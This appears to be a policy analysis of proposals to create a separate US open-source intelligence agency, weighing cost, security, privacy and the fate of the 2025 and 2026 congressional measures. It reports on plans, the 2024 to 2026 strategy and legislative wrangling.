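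With at most a twentieth of the staff in Usher's plan, Gauthier's agency would be cheaper to try and easier to close. But he gives it many duties. It would supply the executive branch with trusted news, set standards for judging information, look for bias in the mainstream media and check the government's AI models for errors or tampering. A hundred people could hardly do all of this well. Unlike Usher's plan, Gauthier's would also invite the objection that a government office shouldn't be grading the American press.

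Both men expect independence to end the bias towards secrets. A separate agency would be free of that bias, but CIA analysts could still ignore what it sent them.

### Disruption and a new silo

Richard, a senior official in the directorate that houses the CIA's open-source unit, replied to Usher in the same issue of the CIA's journal with *Open Source at a Critical Point in History*. Drawing on experience with other new intelligence organisations, he estimated that clarifying roles and building new structures would take six months to a year. He argued that the United States couldn't spare that time in its competition with China.

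Richard made that argument in September 2024. On his timetable, a reorganisation begun then would have finished by now, more than two years later. The disruption could last longer than he expected, since Usher concedes that Congress would have to authorise and fund the agency and that hiring staff and finding buildings would take considerable time. Still, a delay of a year or so is a weak reason to reject a permanent change. Richard says little about Usher's other points, such as duplicate purchases, and relies mostly on the unit's recent improvements, especially its AI platform. His directorate would also lose the unit under Usher's proposal.

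Scott takes more seriously the objection that a separate agency would undo the effort since 9/11 to integrate intelligence. He answers that keeping open-source work inside the secret agencies hasn't integrated it well. He adds that open-source work differs from espionage, interception and imagery more than those differ from one another, and each of them has its own agency. He also expects competition from good open-source reporting to push the secret agencies to focus on the secrets that matter most.

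Scott is right that the present arrangement has a poor record, but a separate agency would have a drawback he doesn't address. Somebody would still have to combine the open and secret material, and staff without clearances couldn't read the result. They might never learn which of their reports were useful and which were wrong.

### Tailored support and central buying

Different agencies need different things from open sources. A military unit may want to know what is behind the next hill, while a CIA analyst may want to understand a country's politics. The roundtable's critics worried that a central agency would serve neither very well.

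Supporters mostly reply that the existing agencies would keep open-source teams of their own. Gauthier and Rasmussen both provide for this, as does The Cipher Brief's *Separating OSINT from the Secret World Strengthens Both*, which also supports separation. This answers the objection, but the more teams stay where they are, the less the new agency consolidates. Under Usher's plan, a team might also need another agency's permission to buy data for an urgent operation.

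Usher hopes that central buying would save money. Agencies often pay several times for access to the same data, and nobody requires them to share what they buy. A single buyer could spot the duplicates and bargain for lower prices. But Nixon and Brad Ahlskog, his counterpart at the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the roundtable that earlier attempts to cut costs this way had had little success. According to Pulju, they already couldn't afford all the data their colleagues wanted.

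Central buying might save less than hoped, because a company that loses several separate sales can charge more for one licence covering every agency. A more reliable benefit would be a proper list of the data the government owns, which Usher says it lacks.

### Security and the November 2026 breach

An open-source agency has to know what the rest of the government wants to find out, and those questions can be sensitive even when the answers are public. Most participants at the roundtable thought this was manageable. Pulju reports one person's quip that anybody could guess the topics on the government's list of intelligence priorities in about ten minutes. That is probably true of broad topics such as China's navy, but a specific search, such as an analyst's week-long search for a particular shipyard manager, is much harder to guess.

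The November 2026 breach of the CIA and Director of National Intelligence's open-source system, which Starks reported, showed that this risk is real. But it happened under the existing arrangement, in which the CIA's open-source officers all hold clearances, so it isn't by itself evidence against a new agency.

The breach matters for the design of a separate agency. Rasmussen would protect unclassified networks with stronger login checks and AI-based defences instead of cutting them off from the internet. The CIA declined to comment on the breach, so outsiders can't judge whether these measures would have stopped it. Usher's agency would carry a further risk because it would hold purchase records for the whole intelligence community, and a single theft could expose them all. Its staff could hide their real interests among decoy searches, though the roundtable participants acknowledged that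 this would add to the cost.

### What a new agency would still have to decide

Favere, who spent 15 years in the CIA's open-source unit and its predecessor, thinks most reformers skip the questions that practitioners argue about. These are how much specialists need to clean up and organise data before colleagues can use it, and when and in what form it should reach them. Favere also thinks nobody has explained the need for a major change clearly enough to justify the expense and disruption. Favere still wants intelligence leaders to act forcefully, and doubts that half measures will achieve much.

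The biggest of these questions is whether the field should centre on data analysis or on knowledge of languages, cultures and history. Zegart's plan leans towards data analysis, since it would put offices in technology hubs and borrow engineers from industry. Those engineers could build tools to sort millions of Chinese documents, but they would be less likely than regional specialists to think of counting the pockets on a uniform.

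## What are the alternatives, and what has the US government done?

The other three speakers at the 2024 roundtable agreed with Usher that the intelligence community was neglecting open sources, but each wanted to fix this without a new agency. The organisers had asked all four to push their cases hard, so their positions were probably more one-sided than the policies they would pursue in office. They accepted that the government could combine parts of several plans.

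### Strengthen the existing units

Emily Harding would keep the federated arrangement and give it more money and people. She runs the intelligence programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and was once deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee. In her plan, the CIA's Open Source Enterprise would lead the other agencies' programmes. It would use AI tools such as OSIRIS to translate and summarise more material and to spot bias in sources. It would also send its reports to more readers inside and outside the intelligence community.

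Harding also wants a senior champion for open sources. This could be the head of a promoted CIA unit, or a new official in the Director of National Intelligence's office whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. According to Pulju, Harding argued that rank and symbols matter more in Washington than formal authority over budgets. The champion would publicise successes and send "rock star" officers to work in other units, where colleagues would learn to respect them.

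The plan would cause little disruption, and each agency could keep a team suited to its own work. Harding also doubted that a new agency would get more money or authority than the existing units. She did not estimate the cost of her plan.

Its main weakness is that a champion without formal power can't stop an agency from spending its open-source money on something else, which participants said already happens. Harding's point about rank is plausible inside the CIA, where the champion would be the equal of the heads of operations and analysis, but the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency doesn't answer to any of them.

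### Set up a small consortium

Kristin Wood spent 20 years at the CIA, some of them as a deputy director in its Open Source Center, and now runs a technology start-up. She thinks the government can't keep up with the thousands of companies and groups that collect and analyse open information, an industry she valued at $58 billion. She argues that it should create a non-profit consortium to find the companies and groups it needs, instead of competing with them.

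The consortium would have 20 to 30 staff from the private sector and a few intelligence officers. An agency with a question about, say, a Chinese port could bring it to the staff, who would look for a company or volunteer group able to answer it. They would also vet sources, set prices, promote common standards and pass data to the agencies. Wood suggested they might also run an automated news feed, a "Drudge Report" for the intelligence community.

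Wood thought $20 million might be enough to operate the consortium at first, about a fiftieth of the budget for Usher's agency. At that price, the consortium would be cheap to try and to abandon. But the two budgets aren't directly comparable, since the $20 million would pay for the matchmakers and not for much of the data.

A body this small might also make little difference. The agencies would still hold most of the money, and most participants doubted that they would choose to spend it on open sources. The consortium would have a conflict of interest too, because it would set prices and vet sources while its member companies sold to the government.

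### Buy it from companies

Sam Gordy proposes that the government buy the overwhelming majority of its open-source collection and analysis. Gordy is president of the US arm of Janes, which sells these services, so his employer would gain from the plan. He is also a former naval intelligence officer with about 40 years in the field.

In Gordy's plan, each agency would decide what it needed and pay a company to produce it. The government would keep a small unit for niche subjects and save its spies for questions only they could answer. Gordy expects large savings because companies that do unclassified work spend less on security and staff. They can also add people quickly in a crisis, so the government wouldn't have to pay for experts on every country just in case.

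He offered Janes as proof that companies can do the work well. Janes rates the access and credibility of some 700 people who give it information, and records how reliable each has been. He also said Janes already sells intelligence directly to parts of the Joint Staff, the military staff at the Pentagon, bypassing the staff's own intelligence directorate. These sales are good evidence of demand, but they don't show that buying is cheaper.

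Gordy's plan might cost more, because companies need a profit and the government would start paying for public material that it now collects itself. Pulju's comparison of the plans lists fewer government officers and more funds under Gordy's.

A bigger problem is that the government would lose the people who can judge what it is buying. Without its own open-source specialists, it would struggle to tell a careful report from a careless one, and the sellers would know that. Several participants also thought Gordy underrated the danger to companies' sources. A foreign government might arrest one of them for what looked like outsourced espionage, and Washington would get the blame.

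### The dispute over Americans' data

All these plans involve buying data, and commercial data on the locations of millions of phones usually includes Americans. Harding and Wood disagreed about how to handle this.

Wood argued that intelligence agencies need commercial data that includes information about Americans, both to compete with China and to follow spies and traffickers across borders. American companies and some US adversaries already have this data. She hoped companies would help find ways to protect privacy, but thought the need for the data justified amending the 1947 National Security Act, the legal basis for the intelligence community. She suggested the changes might include creating a domestic intelligence agency, partly to address worries about police getting the information.

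Harding called Americans' privacy a "third rail" with Congress and thought the agencies should avoid it, which would limit what they could report on some of Wood's subjects. Jason Barrett, the intelligence community's open-source executive, tended to agree with her. Gordy's company follows European privacy law, so it can't prepare much intelligence on individuals.

The law gives the agencies considerable discretion over commercial data. Defense One's *Industry groups push to keep open-source measures in annual intelligence bill* reports that the Director of National Intelligence's office issued guidance on such data in 2024 but did not require agencies to get a warrant before buying or searching it. Critics call such purchases a way around the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches.

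House members went much further in Harding's direction. A section of the House Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) would have required every agency to purge public or commercial information about a "United States person" that it had collected incidentally. The term normally covers American companies as well as citizens and permanent residents, and the section contained no exceptions. Read literally, it could have forced an analyst to delete a Chinese newspaper article because it mentioned Boeing. The section never became law.

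Adversaries can buy the data, as Wood says, but that is as much a reason to restrict its sale as to buy it. In May 2026, Senator Ron Wyden proposed an amendment to stop intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data. He argued that a company working for the intelligence community shouldn't also sell the whereabouts of intelligence officers. The Senate Intelligence Committee rejected the amendment by nine votes to eight, according to its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), although its bill the year before had included the same idea.

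### The 2024 to 2026 strategy

The executive branch has mostly followed Harding's approach. In March 2024, three months before the roundtable, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published an open-source intelligence strategy that kept the federated arrangement and set four priorities.

The strategy called for agencies to coordinate their data purchases and share what they bought, so that two of them didn't pay for the same shipping records. Agencies would also manage collection together, deciding who would look for what and checking that open-source collectors and spies weren't duplicating each other's work. The strategy also called for faster adoption of new tools, especially AI and language technology, and for common professional standards, with training for specialists and the wider workforce.

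They left out the champion, and the CIA director remained functional manager. The strategy therefore tests only part of Harding's plan.

Pulju credits the National Open Source Committee with notable early progress in coordinating data purchases, listing the tools that agencies own and setting up common training. He works for the CIA, which leads that committee, and he gives no figures. Two years later, the House Intelligence Committee called progress on open sources "uneven and slow".

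A law passed in December 2023 told the Director of National Intelligence to make certain updates to open-source policy and submit a plan. In their fiscal 2026 bill, House members proposed freezing two percent of the account that funds the director's office until the director confirmed that both were done. Two percent of the unclassified part alone was more than $13 million.

The strategy's period ends this month. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it worked because they don't know how much agencies spend on open sources, how many people they employ to work on them, or how often they buy the same data twice. Congress has been trying to get similar figures.

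### What the House tried in 2025

The House Intelligence Committee formed a subcommittee on open-source intelligence in February 2025. On 10 September, the committee passed an intelligence bill for fiscal 2026 (House Intelligence Committee, 2025). A spokesperson told Defense One that the bill contained the first title on open-source intelligence.

Under the text that the committee reported in November, the Director of National Intelligence would name an official for each of six areas across the whole intelligence community, including training, technology, data purchases and the management of collection. One person could hold several or all of these posts, so the director could have used the bill to create something close to Harding's champion. News coverage suggested instead that every spy agency would have to appoint a senior open-source official.

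This official would have had some help that Harding thought less important. In direct response to the complaint about agencies raiding open-source budgets, the bill would have required agency heads to get the director's approval before moving or cutting open-source money above a certain amount. The director would also have named an official to prevent duplicate data purchases, and before buying a dataset, military intelligence agencies would have had to check whether another of them already had it.

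Under other sections, staff who collect open information would have taken a common training course, and the director would have revised the rules on how analysts cite open sources. Agencies would have reported how many people they assign to open-source work, and their finance chiefs would have audited the spending on it.

None of this would have created an open-source agency. The bill would even have repealed a section of the 2004 intelligence reform law in which Congress urged the director to set up an open-source centre. In the same bill, the committee proposed a National Counterintelligence Center to lead the work of catching foreign spies, with a Senate-confirmed director who would have had a separate budget programme and the power to give other agencies orders. Members were evidently willing to build a strong central body for counterintelligence, but they chose coordination for open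 sources.

### Why the measures failed

The Senate's version of the bill lacked these provisions, so their survival depended on negotiations between the two chambers. Industry groups and former officials wrote to congressional leaders in support. Signers included Wood and companies such as Babel Street, which sells intelligence drawn from public and commercial data and would probably gain from a larger market. In one letter, the signers argued that recent AI systems let the intelligence community use unclassified datasets at scale for the first time.

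A lobbyist for the measures said that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wanted an exemption, while a second person familiar with the matter confirmed only that the agency wasn't backing the measures. A Senate aide told Defense One that the whole Defense Department and some other parts of the intelligence community were opposed. None of these agencies publicly explained why. Defense One suggested that they feared losing control over their missions, budgets or legal powers. That seems likely, given the new limits on moving money, but they could also reasonably have objected to the broad purging rule.

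The opposition fits Zegart's view that existing agencies won't reform themselves. It is also discouraging for Usher, because his proposed agency could block other agencies' data purchases, and these agencies resisted much milder controls.

Congress passed the final version in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). It dropped the open-source title and the counterintelligence centre but kept a set of AI provisions, including one on how intelligence agencies develop and use AI, and a ban on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

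Even if a bill had passed, it might have changed less than its supporters hoped. In the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the two committees complained that the government had not set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine, as an earlier law required, and had not responded to repeated questions from Congress.

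### A second attempt in 2026

On 20 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its bill for fiscal 2027, which includes new open-source measures. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to give Congress specific figures on open-source spending and the number of civilian and military staff assigned to the work. The bill also aims to improve sharing between agencies.

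Another measure calls for a study of how AI could help manage open-source collection. An AI system might, for instance, check whether public material already answers a question before anyone uses a satellite to investigate it. The study could be useful, but it would not commit any agency to using such a system.

As the committee describes them, the 2026 measures rely more on reporting and evaluation than on control. The measure closest to creating an agency is a review of possible "services of common concern", in which one organisation does a job for all the others, as the old broadcast service did with its translations. Separately, Representative Greg Steube's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed in mid-2026 that the director assess open-source capabilities across the whole intelligence community.

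The House committee also wants to enforce limits on what satellite companies with government contracts can show the public, when the images could harm national security. Like this year's restrictions on Middle East imagery, these limits would mostly hurt people outside government.

The Senate committee again took a different approach. Its fiscal 2027 bill has a title on AI but no section on open-source intelligence. The bill would confirm that the head of the National Security Agency directs and coordinates signals intelligence across the intelligence community. Open-source officials have long wanted that kind of authority for their own field.

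The senators would also shrink the Director of National Intelligence's office, to which the House would give new open-source duties. They would abolish its chief data officer, innovation unit and foreign languages programme. Another Senate provision could affect a body like Wood's consortium, because it would stop the director's office from using one of its main accounts to fund analytic work by non-profits that take money from foreign governments, with some governments exempted.

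Congress had apparently not settled on a final fiscal 2027 act by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass one before its term ends on 3 January, both bills will lapse. The open-source subcommittee will also end with this Congress unless the next House Intelligence Committee sets it up again.

### Where the advocates stand

Some advocates have worked for these smaller steps. The advocacy arm of Usher's organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, lobbied for the House's 2025 measures, as did the OSINT Foundation, a professional association for the government's open-source practitioners. A group can support these measures and still want an agency, and they may have been the only proposal with a chance of passing.

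In 2005, Eliot Jardines, the OSINT Foundation's executive director, became the first official to oversee open sources for the Director of National Intelligence. In *Eliot Jardines on OSINT's Role in National Security*, Edwards (2026) reports his case for raising the standard of open-source tradecraft, the methods analysts use to find and check material. Better tradecraft would help under any of the four plans and doesn't require Congress to act.
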